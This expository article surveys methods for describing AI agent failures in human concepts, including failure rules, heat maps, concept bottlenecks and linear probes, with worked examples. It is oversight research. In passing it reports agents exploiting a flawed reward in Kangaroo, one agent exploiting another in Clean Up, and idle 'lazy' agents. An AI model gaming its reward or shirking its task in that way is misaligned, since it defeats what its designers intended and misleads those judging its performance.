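# Describing agent failures in human concepts when the inputs are pixels or text

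## Failure descriptions, and why pixels and tokens make them hard

A failure description states when or how an artificial agent fails, in terms a person can check. An example is "the robot drops the object when the object is transparent". An agent is any system that acts over several steps, such as a robot arm, a program that plays a video game or a language model that edits software. Its policy is the function that turns what it observes into its next action. A run is one attempt at one task, from the start to success or failure. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error from a numerical reward, usually call a run an "episode"; people who work on language-model agents call it a "trajectory". The reader of a failure description is the overseer, the person who must decide whether to trust, stop or correct the agent.

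At each step the policy receives a list of numbers or symbols. Each entry is a state feature, which may be a speed, the brightness of one pixel, or a token (a word or piece of a word that a language model uses as its unit of text). A concept is a property that a person can name and check, such as "the gripper holds the bowl". Nearly all the difficulty of describing failures in concepts arises because a pixel's brightness is far from being a concept, whereas a speed is already close to one.

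### Scoring a description against runs

Describing failures requires first deciding what counts as one. *ACTER* (2024), a method for explaining learned policies, defines failure as a yes-or-no function of the agent's state and lets people choose the function. For example, a developer might count a car crash as a failure, while a passenger might count driving faster than they like.

A failure description is then a rule that is true or false of each run, so anyone can measure how well it matches the failures. As an example, we can apply the description "the run fails when the object is transparent" to ten invented runs of a robot arm.

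| Run | Object transparent? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | failure |
| 2 | yes | failure |
| 3 | yes | success |
| 4 | yes | failure |
| 5 | no | failure |
| 6 | no | success |
| 7 | no | success |
| 8 | no | failure |
| 9 | no | success |
| 10 | no | success |

Precision is the share of matching runs that fail. Four runs match and three of them fail, so precision is 3/4, or 0.75. Recall is the share of failures that match. Five runs fail and the description covers three of them, so recall is 3/5, or 0.6. If an overseer stops the arm whenever it meets a transparent object, one stop in four will be needless, and the overseer will still miss two failures in five. Neither number means much alone, because the rule "every run fails" has perfect recall but a precision of only 0.5, the arm's failure rate.

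### The easy case: inputs with names

*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) introduces STARLA, a method that learns rules of this kind automatically. STARLA searches for failing runs with a genetic algorithm, which splices and alters recorded runs and keeps the ones that look closest to failure. It then fits a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to separate failing runs from the rest.

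One of Zolfagharian and colleagues' two test cases was Cart-Pole, a standard exercise in which an agent pushes a cart left or right along a track to keep a hinged pole upright. The state has four named features: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. They counted a run as faulty if the cart moved more than 2.4 units from the centre of the track. A pole that tips past 12 degrees also ends the run, but they treated that as normal behaviour because only leaving the track can cause damage.

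The tree did not ask about the four features directly. The agent had learned a value for each action in each state, its estimate of the total reward to come after that action (a Q-value), and STARLA grouped states by those estimates. It divides each value by a bucket width d and rounds up. Two states s₁ and s₂ fall into the same abstract state when the results agree for every action a:

⌈Q(s₁, a)/d⌉ = ⌈Q(s₂, a)/d⌉

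If d is 1, a state with values 41.3 for "left" and 40.2 for "right" becomes (42, 41), and so does a state with values 41.8 and 40.9. The method treats them as one state because the agent's estimates for both are nearly the same. This width reduced about 250,000 recorded states to 1,035 abstract ones. A separate classifier that predicted faults from the abstract states was right 97% of the time at d = 1, but only 63% with very narrow buckets (195,073 abstract states) and 77% with very wide ones (four abstract states).

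Each run then became a list of yes-or-no entries recording which abstract states occurred in it, ignoring their order. One rule from the tree is "not S5, and S12, and S23", which means that a run that visits abstract states 12 and 23 but never 5 will probably fail.

Nobody can act on that rule as it stands, because S12 is a pair of reward estimates, which don't show where the cart is. So Zolfagharian and colleagues went back to the original states inside each bucket, examined the distributions of position, velocity, angle and angular velocity, and took the medians. In S12 and S23, the cart is near the right border and the pole leans hard to the right. The agent can only catch the pole by pushing the cart further right, which takes it over the border. In S5, the cart is right of centre with room to spare and the pole is nearly upright, so the agent can still recover. With these descriptions,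 an overseer can expect a fault when the pole leans strongly towards a border that is already close.

On Cart-Pole, the rules reached a median precision of 98.75% and a median recall of 98.90% on a data set built to be half failures. These figures imply that the rules wrongly match a little over 1% of sound runs. Precision also depends heavily on the proportion of failures. This agent left the track in about a third of its random runs, and at that rate the rules' precision would barely change. If one run in a hundred failed, the same error rates would give a precision of about 44%, because the false matches would come from a much larger pool of sound runs. Zolfagharian and colleagues expect faults to be much rarer in real-world agents than in their benchmark. The scores could also be inflated because the failing runs came from the genetic search and the sound ones from random play, so a tree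 could separate them partly by their source.

Still, the translation step worked, and it worked because every state in every bucket carried four numbers that already meant something.

### The same method without names

*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) shows what happens when inputs no longer have names. It fits decision trees that imitate trained agents in several games. These trees predict actions rather than failures, but reading them poses the same problem. In LunarLander, where the agent lands a small spacecraft, the inputs are physical quantities. One branch tests whether vertical velocity is below −0.05, then whether angular velocity is below 0.02, then whether vertical velocity is below −0.1, and ends at "fire the main engine". A person can understand this as braking because the craft is falling too fast.

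In Ms. Pac-Man the input is the screen, which a neural network first condenses into 16 numbers. The corresponding branch tests whether F13 is at most 0.81, F7 at most 1.97 and F11 at most 20.08, and ends at "action 7". Qian and colleagues also had a multimodal language model put the branch into plain language. The model wrote that the agent took action 7 because F13 exceeded its threshold while F7 and F11 fell below theirs. This explanation is fluent but doesn't help a reader, because the feature names have no human meaning.

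Poor imitation does not explain the difference, because the unreadable tree was the better copy. For agents trained with the same algorithm, the full Ms. Pac-Man tree scored almost exactly as many points as the original agent, while the LunarLander tree kept about 82% of the original score. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) states more generally that people can explain a decision tree part by part when its inputs are interpretable.

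Rules over raw pixels are worse. The Ms. Pac-Man agent receives four stacked frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 values. A failure rule might begin "the pixel in row 31, column 60 is brighter than 0.5". That pixel belongs to a ghost in one frame and to a wall or a pellet in others, so the condition has no constant meaning for a reader to learn. The rule also stops matching if the ghost moves two pixels to the left, even though the danger is unchanged.

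Vision-language-action models are robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* that these models do very well on standard benchmarks, but their performance drops sharply after a change of camera viewpoint. The same change puts every object on different pixels, so a rule written in terms of pixels would stop applying just when the overseer needed it.

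In simple games, a program can recover names from pixels. Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021), in *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*, joined neighbouring pixels of the same colour into sprites, the moving figures of a game, and gave each sprite a position and a velocity. A decision tree that used these sprites as input picked the same action as the agent about 92% of the time in Breakout and 94% in Gopher. The method relies on figures drawn in flat colours against a plain background. The researchers expect it would need extending for games with richer graphics, such as StarCraft. It would need much more extension to handle a photograph of a kitchen.

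Yet people can often easily describe a failure using concepts that are not explicit in the inputs. In *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) studied an agent that played Seaquest, a submarine game, from 84-by-84-pixel images. They trained a second network to generate game screens and searched for screens on which the agent valued a given action highly. For every action, many of these screens showed an almost empty oxygen meter, although going up is the only sensible move then. They then watched the agent play and found that it mostly died of suffocation, not collisions. "It does not surface when oxygen is low" describes this failure well, but it relies on the concept of low oxygen, which people supplied by looking at the images.

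Failures in text are also hard to describe, even though tokens, unlike pixels, are words or parts of words, because runs are long and single tokens don't reliably show what happened. According to *TrajAudit* (2026), a method for diagnosing coding agents, a run on a software repository often takes from 20 to more than 100 steps, with over 5,000 characters per step on average. A short run is therefore about 100,000 characters and a long one about 500,000. The word "error" appears both in runs where the agent broke something and in runs where it found and repaired a fault, so a rule over single tokens would confuse the two. Such a rule would also separate "file not found" from "no such file", which report the same event but share only one word.

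### What a heat map leaves out

The most common response to pixel inputs has been the heat map, also called a saliency or attribution map, which colours the parts of an image that influenced the model's output. One method, used on Atari agents in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), is to blur a small patch of the screen and measure how much the policy's internal representation changes. Repeating this across the screen produces a map of where information matters to the agent.

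Guo and colleagues compared such maps with a model of where expert players look, using 100 frames per game taken just before the agent lost a life. In Montezuma's Revenge, the maps resembled human attention less than usual, and in one frame the agent ignored an enemy that the human model picked out. In Ms. Pac-Man, they resembled it more than usual. The agent attended to the ghost as a person would, but still ran into it. Heat maps can therefore help distinguish failures of attention from bad decisions. But ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man are sometimes deadly and sometimes edible, and a bright patch on a ghost doesn't show whether the agent took it for a threat or for food.

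Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes the point with a photograph of a dog. The map of evidence for a Siberian husky highlights essentially the same parts of the image as the map of evidence for a transverse flute, even though the two interpretations are very different.

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested whether this matters in practice with 1,150 participants. People studied an image classifier's outputs, with or without heat maps, and then had to predict its output on new images. The maps helped when the classifier used the snow in the background to tell huskies from wolves, because the location was enough to reveal what it was using. On a pair of fox species that the classifier often confused, none of the six kinds of map tested improved predictions. Colin and colleagues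 suggest that this is because knowing that the ear matters does not reveal whether the classifier responds to a pointed ear or a round one. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) likewise concludes that attribution methods in general leave people to guess what the model detects in the regions they highlight.

Even the location information in a heat map can mislead an overseer. *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2020) found that policies for seven Atari games without randomness could each be reduced to a fixed sequence of actions that ignored the screen, with no loss of performance. An overseer reading heat maps of those agents would naturally have made up a strategy to explain the highlighted regions.

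### Where concepts can come from

If the inputs carry no concepts, someone has to supply them, and researchers do so at three different points.

- **Built into the agent.** Designers can make the policy act through named properties, either with a layer of concept scores (a concept bottleneck) or with features that a vision-language model helps to supply, the approach of *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025).
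- **Read from its activations.** Researchers can leave the agent as it is and look for concepts in its internal numbers, for instance with a probe, a small classifier that learns to recognise a labelled concept there.
- **Written from its behaviour.** People or language models can read recorded runs and put into words what goes wrong, as in *AgentRx* (2026), where manual study of failed runs by language-model agents led to nine categories of root cause.

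An activation is the vector of numbers that one layer of a neural network computes for an input. A toy layer with four coordinates might return (0.2, −1.3, 0, 0.7). Like pixels, these numbers don't come with names. Ahmed and colleagues explain that a policy represents many more things than a layer has numbers, so several things have to share each number.

Many activation-based methods give each run a risk score instead of a yes or no, so their precision and recall depend on the threshold for raising an alarm. AUROC, which needs no threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 0.5. If two failures score 0.9 and 0.4 and two successes score 0.6 and 0.1, the failure scores higher in three of the four failure-success pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. On one robot policy, Ahmed and colleagues reached 0.991 with named internal features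 and 0.988 with the whole activation, so restricting the monitor to named features did not make detection worse in that case.

Two further measures help quantify how much a concept reveals about failure. Entropy is the amount of uncertainty about an outcome, in bits. Five of the ten runs in the table fail, so the result is as uncertain as a fair coin flip and has an entropy of 1 bit. If only one in ten failed, entropy would be 0.47 bits, since "success" would usually be a safe guess. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing lowers the entropy of another. Once the overseer knows whether the object is transparent, the average uncertainty about the result falls from 1 bit to about 0.88, so the mutual information between transparency and failure is about 0.12 bits. The remaining 0.88 bits may come from chance, or from something missing from the concept vocabulary (the fixed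 set of concepts the description may use), such as glare on the table or a gripper that closes too early.

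## Policies that must act through named concepts

The most direct way to make an agent use named concepts is to let it act only on them. In a concept bottleneck, a neural network turns the input into a short list of concept scores, each a numerical estimate that a named property holds, and chooses an action from those scores alone. If a robot arm drops a bowl, the overseer can check the scores from just before the drop, and change one to see whether the policy would have acted differently.

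### From input to concept scores to decision

Researchers had built systems of this kind for recognising faces and animals by 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived the idea in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). They resized one layer of a standard network to have one number per concept, and trained each number to match its concept.

The first part of the network, g, maps an input x to concept scores g(x), and the second part, f, maps those scores to a prediction f(g(x)). One task was to grade the severity of arthritis from knee x-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists already assess, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The other was to identify which of 200 species a photographed bird belonged to, using 112 attributes such as wing colour. Training needs examples labelled with both the concepts c and the right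 answer y. After training, the network estimates the concepts itself.

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts. L_C measures the error in the concepts, and L_Y measures the error in the final answer.

| Training | Concept part g | Decision part f |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | minimises L_C(g(x), c) | minimises L_Y(f(c), y), learning from the true concepts |
| Sequential | minimises L_C(g(x), c), then stays fixed | minimises L_Y(f(g(x)), y), learning from g's scores |
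| Joint | learns together with f | both minimise L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c) |

Suppose g often misses bone spurs. Under independent training, f is trained only on correct spur labels, so it uses g's score as if it were always correct. Under sequential training, f can learn to give that score less weight. Joint training lets the score itself move away from the spur labels towards whatever predicts arthritis best, and λ controls how far. At λ = 0, the concept labels have no influence and the model is an ordinary network. As λ grows very large, joint training approaches sequential training.

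The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the x-rays, where the joint and sequential versions had a typical error of 0.418 grades, compared with 0.441 for a standard network. It did reduce accuracy on the birds. The standard network got the species wrong 17.5% of the time, the joint bottleneck 19.9%, and the other two bottlenecks about 24%. The bottlenecks got about 3% of the bird attributes wrong, compared with 9% for probes on the standard network's activations.

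A concept intervention replaces a concept score with the correct value and recomputes the decision. In image recognition, *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) raised the scores of concepts that the labels marked as present. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, this corrected 41% of the model's errors and changed 2.7% of its correct answers. Further changes to the concept scores might correct some of the remaining errors, since the edit was mild and did not lower scores that were wrongly high.

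Interventions only make sense if the input affects the decision solely through the scores. Koh and colleagues point out that if f also receives the raw input, changing one score doesn't change the information f gets directly from that input. An intervention also changes the model's estimate of a concept, not the world. Swelling doesn't cause arthritis, but a model may use it as evidence, so correcting a wrong swelling score can improve the diagnosis.

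### Adding a concept loss to the reward

An agent usually has no list of right answers to learn from, only a reward. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, therefore keeps the concept loss and swaps the answer loss for whatever loss the reinforcement learning algorithm already uses:

L = L_RL + λ L_C

L_RL pushes the policy towards actions that earn more reward. L_C sums the errors in the concept scores, using squared error for quantities such as a teammate's position and log loss for yes-or-no concepts. If the policy gives "my teammate is holding soup" a score of 0.8, the log loss is −ln 0.8 (about 0.22) when the teammate is holding soup and −ln 0.2 (about 1.61) when it isn't. With λ = 0.1, the value Grupen used in a cooking game, these losses add 0.02 and 0.16 to the total loss.

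Acting through named concepts only works if the concepts capture what the task requires. On Cart-Pole, *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that policies failed to learn at all when they had too few concepts or identified them too inaccurately.

It also helps to check whether the policy's actions depend on its concepts. *Prism* (2026) did this for agents that play Go. In each of 500 positions, it replaced the assigned concept with five alternatives, and the chosen move changed in 69.4% of the 2,500 trials. One concept, C16, was active in only 15% of positions, yet replacing the moves made under it with random legal ones cut the agent's win rate against the program GnuGo from 100% to 51.8%. But an overseer who knows only the label "C16" can't tell which positions to worry about, and a failure description needs to identify those positions as well as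 establish the concept's causal role.

### Locating the fault in a failed run

A hypothetical robot arm has to put a bowl on a shelf. Its vocabulary contains two concepts, "the gripper holds the bowl" and "the shelf is clear". The policy has learned to lift when the score for "the gripper holds the bowl" is above 0.5 and to close the gripper again when the score is below 0.5.

In one failed run, the bowl is transparent and the gripper closes on air. The holding score is 0.9, so the arm lifts without the bowl. The overseer resets the scene, changes the score to 0 at that step and lets the policy continue. The policy closes the gripper again, catches the bowl and finishes the task. The failure therefore came from the wrong holding score, since the policy acted correctly once the score was changed. If the same thing happens in other runs with transparent bowls, the overseer can write that the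 arm lifts too early when the bowl is transparent because the policy wrongly scores the bowl as held.

In another run, the arm is holding the bowl and a cup is standing on the shelf. Both scores are right (1 for holding, 0 for a clear shelf), but the arm still puts the bowl down on the cup. To test whether the policy uses the shelf score, the overseer can change it to 1 and back. If the action stays the same, the policy is ignoring the shelf, and the description becomes "the arm puts the bowl down whether or not the shelf is clear".

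An agent can also fail despite correct scores because a concept is missing. Suppose the arm tips a bowl of soup as it lifts. A full bowl and an empty one need different movements but get the same scores on these two concepts, so a policy that uses only those scores can't treat them differently. Finding such a pair of situations is good evidence that the failure comes from the vocabulary rather than the policy.

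Many policies and environments involve chance, so a failed run might succeed on a second attempt even if no concept is corrected. The overseer should replay the run several times unchanged for comparison. If two concepts are wrong, correcting only one may achieve nothing. Exact replays also need a simulator or a scene that someone can reset.

The corrections must also be right. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tested this with a concept bottleneck on an artificial image task about robots. The model alone was right 84.5% of the time. Perfect correction of at most one uncertain concept per robot raised this to 91.8%, and an expert's corrections raised it to 88.6%, but a language model's corrections lowered it to 83.9%. The paper also describes a problem with one type of bottleneck, which represents each concept with a learned vector for "present" and another for "absent". When the model can't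 detect a concept, the two vectors end up nearly identical, so a correction has almost no effect. The failure to detect the concept then looks like a bad decision.

*Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) provides the best demonstration on physical agents. Two wheeled robots defended a goal against two attackers in a game of tag. The defenders' policy had to act through five groups of concepts: whether an opponent was in tagging range, which strategy the attackers were following, which opponent to chase, and the angle and distance to each opponent. The researchers trained the policy in simulation, then moved it to real robots without further training. In some games, a program replaced all wrong concept scores with the true values at each step.

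| Concepts corrected | Win rate, simulation | Win rate, real robots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 25% |
| All | 84% | 95% |
| Angle and distance only | 78% | 80% |
| Range, strategy and target only | 84% | 20% |
| All except strategy | 81% | 60% |

The policy used its concepts well, since it won nearly every real game once the scores were right. The robots lost because they misread the scene, above all the angle and distance to their opponents. This fits the measured errors in the angle, which were typically about 18 degrees in simulation and over 100 degrees on the real robots. An overseer could fairly write that the defenders lose on real robots because they misjudge where the attackers are.

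That description applies to the set of games, not to any single loss, because the researchers compared win rates and did not replay lost games. They also played only 20 real games per condition. Correcting everything except strategy led to about four fewer wins than correcting angle and distance alone, an odd result that could easily be chance.

Zabounidis and colleagues also tested a version with an extra, unnamed channel from input to action, which designers often add to protect performance when the vocabulary is incomplete. This version had no concepts for angle or distance, so any information about them had to pass through the unnamed channel, where an overseer could not correct it. On the real robots, it won 10% of games, and it won none when its remaining concepts were corrected.

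A limitation of the whole experiment is that the policy received positions, speeds and angles from a motion-capture system rather than camera images, so its inputs already had names.

### Teams that depend on one signal, and agents that do nothing

Grupen tested what each agent in a team relies on by replacing a concept score with a fixed value, such as zero, rather than correcting it, and measuring how much reward the team lost. A large loss means that the agent needed the information.

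In the cooking game, two agents share a kitchen, carry tomatoes to a pot and deliver soup. One layout had a full set of ingredients and tools on each side, so a pair could do well by working together or by ignoring each other. Grupen trained ten policies and ran each 100 times with all of an agent's information about its teammate blanked out. In one pair, one agent filled the pot while the other fetched dishes and delivered the soup, and their reward collapsed under blanking. Another pair worked separately on opposite sides, and blanking did not reduce their reward. Reward from runs without blanking would not have shown this difference.

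Blanking one concept at a time showed that the cooperating agents relied almost entirely on which way their teammate was facing. When Grupen trained new agents without that concept, they relied instead on whether the teammate was holding soup. Teams that rely on a single cue are likely to fail with an unfamiliar partner, and this test shows which cue to monitor.

To find lazy agents, Grupen blanked what an agent knew about itself, such as its own position. If both agents were working, the team's reward fell sharply. If one stood still for the whole run, blanking this information for that agent made no difference. When one agent did the work but both shared a workspace, the reward fell slightly, perhaps because the idle agent could still get in the way.

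This test measures how much an agent relies on information, which is not quite the same as how much it contributes. The work on finite-state representations of Atari policies found that some agents can do well by repeating a fixed sequence of actions. A cook with a fixed routine would not need to know its own position, so the test would wrongly classify it as lazy. Watching a few runs would show whether the cook was contributing.

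Grupen's most intricate case was Clean Up, a game in which fruit grows only if someone cleans a polluted river. Blanking Agent 1's concept scores lowered the rewards of both Agent 1 and Agent 2, so an overseer looking only at rewards would have concluded that the two were cooperating. Grupen's graph, which linked interventions with similar effects, showed no direct link between them. Agent 1 was exploiting Agent 4. It tracked Agent 4's orientation and the nearest pollution to judge when the river was clean, then moved in to eat the fruit. Without either concept, Agent 1 lost its way and collided with Agent 2.

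In an earlier workshop paper on the same method, *Concept-based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen, Omidshafiei and colleagues report that the concept policies performed about as well as standard ones. But the method relies on the game's program to supply the true concepts at every step of training.

### The Pong agent that watched the wrong paddle

Many failures depend on how objects relate to each other, which a list of object properties doesn't express directly. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents called SCoBots with a separate layer for relations. The first layer lists the objects on an Atari screen with their type, position, size and colour. The next computes relations between them, such as distance and speed, using fixed, human-readable formulas. A small neural network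 learns to choose actions from these, and the researchers then train a decision tree to imitate the network.

The result is a tree like those in Qian and colleagues' work, but with named concepts at every branch. In a skiing game, for instance, the agent steers right because the horizontal distance to the left flag is more than 15 pixels. Across nine games, SCoBots scored at least as well as standard agents trained on the screen image, and slightly better on five. Some of these gains came from human guidance, including extra rewards defined using the concepts.

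In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The tree showed that the agent chose its moves based on the vertical distance between its own paddle and the enemy's, and largely ignored the ball. This works because the enemy is programmed to follow the ball with a short delay, so the heights of the enemy paddle and the ball are more than 99% correlated. The ball also flickers on the screen, which makes the enemy paddle a more reliable signal.

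The tree therefore implies that the agent will miss the ball when it can't use the enemy paddle to locate it. Delfosse and colleagues tested this in a version of Pong where the enemy plays as usual but is invisible. Both the SCoBots and standard agents that learned from images fell to the level of random play. Heat maps of the standard agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible and did not reveal the problem.

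The researchers repaired the agent by removing the enemy paddle from the objects it could use. Agents restricted in this way could play both ordinary Pong and the version with the invisible enemy. The original policy had clearly misused correct concepts. The ball's position was in the vocabulary and the agent received it accurately, so correcting the scores would not have helped.

Kangaroo had a different problem, a flawed reward. The player, a mother kangaroo, is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her baby, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so agents stay there. After the researchers added a reward based on the distance between mother and baby, the agents completed the level.

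SCoBots leave the hardest step, identifying objects, to other software. Delfosse and colleagues read the objects from the game's memory, not from pixels. When they simulated a detector that missed 5% of objects and misplaced the rest by a few pixels, neural-network versions of the agents still learned comparable policies in every game but Kangaroo. Ms. Pac-Man is also a problem, because a list of objects and distances doesn't describe the walls of a maze.

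### Who labels the concepts

A program can read true concept values from a game's memory millions of times without human labelling, but it can't do this in a kitchen. In *LICORICE*, Ye, Milani and colleagues (2025) asked how few labels a concept policy needs when it learns from images. Their method alternates between training the concept part on labelled images and training the decision part by ordinary reinforcement learning while the concept part is frozen. As the agent improves, it reaches new situations, which supply images for the next round of labelling.

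LICORICE reduces the number of labels it needs in two further ways. It skips many frames because consecutive ones are nearly identical. It also trains several concept models and selects for labeling the frames where they disagree most. If three of five models predict that a door is open and two predict that it is closed, the disagreement score is 1 − 3/5, or 0.4. If all five agree, the score is 0, and a label would probably be wasted.

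With 300 to 5,000 labels, LICORICE's agents earned nearly the maximum reward in all five test environments. A method with unlimited labels used between 1 and 15 million to do the same. A person could plausibly provide 300 labels in an afternoon, but the labels standing in for human ones came from the games' own data, so they were more accurate than a tired annotator's would be.

Ye and colleagues also had GPT-4o, a vision-language model from 2024, do the labelling.

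| Environment | Labels | Share of GPT-4o's labels that were wrong | Reward with GPT-4o, share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey (find a key, open a door) | 300 | 30% | 83% |
| DynamicObstacles (avoid moving objects) | 300 | 13% | 88% |
| Boxing | 3,000 | 82% | under 25% |
| Pong | 5,000 | 87% | under 25% |

It also failed on an image version of Cart-Pole, where the concepts are continuous quantities. The pattern makes sense because a model can tell from one picture whether a door is open, but Boxing requires positions to within a few pixels, and some Pong concepts require comparing several frames. Vision-language models have improved greatly since GPT-4o, so these failures are a poor guide to how current models would perform. The DoorKey result is more interesting for an overseer because the agent earned most of the reward while learning from labels that were wrong nearly a third of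 the time. A good total score therefore does not guarantee that the concept scores in a failure description are true.

Ye and colleagues checked that their policies respond to corrections. They corrupted the concept scores, changing each discrete score at random with probability 0.2, and then restored the true values one concept at a time. Reward rose as they restored more concepts. In DoorKey, correcting only the score for whether the door was open turned a wrong action into the right one. Because the researchers introduced the errors themselves, this shows that corrections can work, but not how often an agent's natural failures come from misread concepts.

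### Language models with a concept layer

Text is harder because a language model has to choose among tens of thousands of tokens, and no short list of concepts contains enough information to do that well. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual compromise, which is to pass information through both named concepts and an unnamed side channel. CB-LLM, a 2025 system, does this and uses adversarial training to remove concept information from the side channel, so that the model has to get that information from the scores for the named concepts.

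The largest attempt so far is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model that Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) present in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. To build a vocabulary, they split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages, had a language model tag each one, and merged the tags into more than 33,000 concepts. They then trained a separate model to label over a trillion tokens of training text with these concepts, more than any human team could have labeled.

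Steerling's concept layer sits just before the output. For each candidate token y, the model computes a score ℓ(y), and the layer makes that score an exact sum:

ℓ(y) = Σ φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

Here φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c, and ρ(y) is a remainder that no named concept explains. Suppose the token "goal" has a score of 3.0, of which "football" contributes 2.0, "informal tone" 0.3 and the remainder 0.7. Removing the football contribution lowers the score to 1.0, which may make the model choose another word. The remainder plays the same role as the unnamed channel in the tag game. If the remainder grew large, the sum would still be exact, but the named concepts would explain little of the score.

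Madsen and colleagues compared models with and without the concept layer over a thousandfold range of training compute. The layer reduced performance slightly, and the gap did not grow with scale. Larger models predicted the concepts more accurately and relied less on the remainder. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times more compute. That comparison does not separate the effect of the concept layer from the effect of extra compute, so the scaling experiments are better evidence that the layer does little harm to performance.

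These results measure how well the model predicts text, how it does on benchmarks and how well its concepts match their names. They don't test an agent on a task with many steps, or whether a description in these concepts predicts new failures. The vocabulary may not suit that purpose either, because its concepts come from the topics and style of documents. For example, a passage from a guide to a Pokémon game received tags such as "video-games", "random-generation" and "informative". Someone overseeing a coding agent would more likely need a concept like "the agent has not run the tests since its last edit", which depends on the history of the run. Each sum also explains only one token, while a command may take dozens of tokens and a run may contain a hundred commands. Someone would still have to work out which of those thousands of sums were relevant to the failure.

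## Reading labelled concepts from a trained agent with probes

A probe can read concepts from the activations of a trained agent, whereas designers must add a concept bottleneck before training. Most of the probes below are linear, meaning they multiply each number in an activation by a weight and add up the results.

### Training a linear probe

Suppose an overseer wants to know whether a robot arm's activations register the concept "the gripper holds the bowl". The work has four steps:

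1. Record the arm over many runs and save the activation h of one layer at every time step.
2. Label each activation 1 if the gripper held the bowl at that moment and 0 if it didn't.
3. Fit a weight vector w and an offset b so that the score s = w · h + b is high for label 1 and low for label 0.
4. Measure accuracy or AUROC on runs that played no part in the fitting.

For the toy activation (0.2, −1.3, 0, 0.7), a probe with fitted weights (1, −0.5, 2, 1) and an offset of −1 gives a score of 0.2 + 0.65 + 0 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.55. The logistic function converts this score to a probability of 1/(1 + e^−0.55) ≈ 0.63, so the probe predicts that the gripper holds the bowl. Researchers usually fit a probe for every layer, because a concept may be easy to read in the middle of a network and hard to read at either end.

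Probes must be tested on whole runs that were left out of training. Neighbouring steps of one run are nearly identical, so a probe trained on step 40 could get step 41 right by recognising the run. A stricter test also changes the surroundings. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) generated street scenes that differed in one property, such as whether a pedestrian was present. For most concepts, they trained probes on scenes from one set of simulated towns and tested them on scenes from a different town. The probes could read whether an object was present in all six small models. The activations had no separate direction for the orientation of a pedestrian or bicycle, and presence became harder to read with distance.

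### Decoding, use and explanation

A probe's high accuracy on new runs is not enough to support every conclusion people might draw from it. Those conclusions involve three separate claims, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Test that supports it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The concept can be decoded | Accuracy on unseen runs, well above that of control probes | The probe tells held bowls from missed ones in new runs |
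| The policy uses the concept | Steering: changing the activation along the concept's direction changes the action | Lowering "holding" makes the arm close its gripper again |
| The concept explains the failure | Correcting the concept in failed runs prevents the failure and leaves sound runs alone | Lowering "holding" just before the arm lifts without the bowl makes it catch the bowl |

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, report a case where probes can decode a concept that has little control over behaviour. They placed robot policies in familiar scenes and changed the instruction to name a different object, visible and within reach. Probes on two of the policies recovered the newly named object almost perfectly. Yet in simulation, the four policies they tested went for the old object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the new one in at most 13%. On real robots,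 the two probed policies completed the new task in 5.8% and 3.3% of trials.

The probes' accuracy is unsurprising, since they took their input from the positions of the instruction's words, one of which names the object. Still, the result rules out the explanation that the policies had lost the information about which object the instruction named. A fair description of the failure would be "the robot takes the object it learned to take in this scene, whatever the instruction names". The evidence for this description comes from the changed instructions, and the probes only help to locate the fault.

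Theodoridis and colleagues use probes in the same way to sort wrong answers about street scenes. They call an error a perceptual failure if a probe can't detect the concept either, and a cognitive failure if the probe detects it but the model still answers wrongly. The two can't be told apart from the model's answers alone, but they probably need different fixes.

### Controls for decoding

With enough training data, a probe may learn the task without much help from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with a language model and 45 parts of speech. As a control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it occurred. A probe can only learn these labels by memorising the one given to each word. A linear probe got 97.2% of the real labels right and 71.2% of the random ones, while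 a probe with one hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%. The hidden-layer probe's accuracy on the real task is much weaker evidence about the language model, because it did almost as well on random labels. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other.

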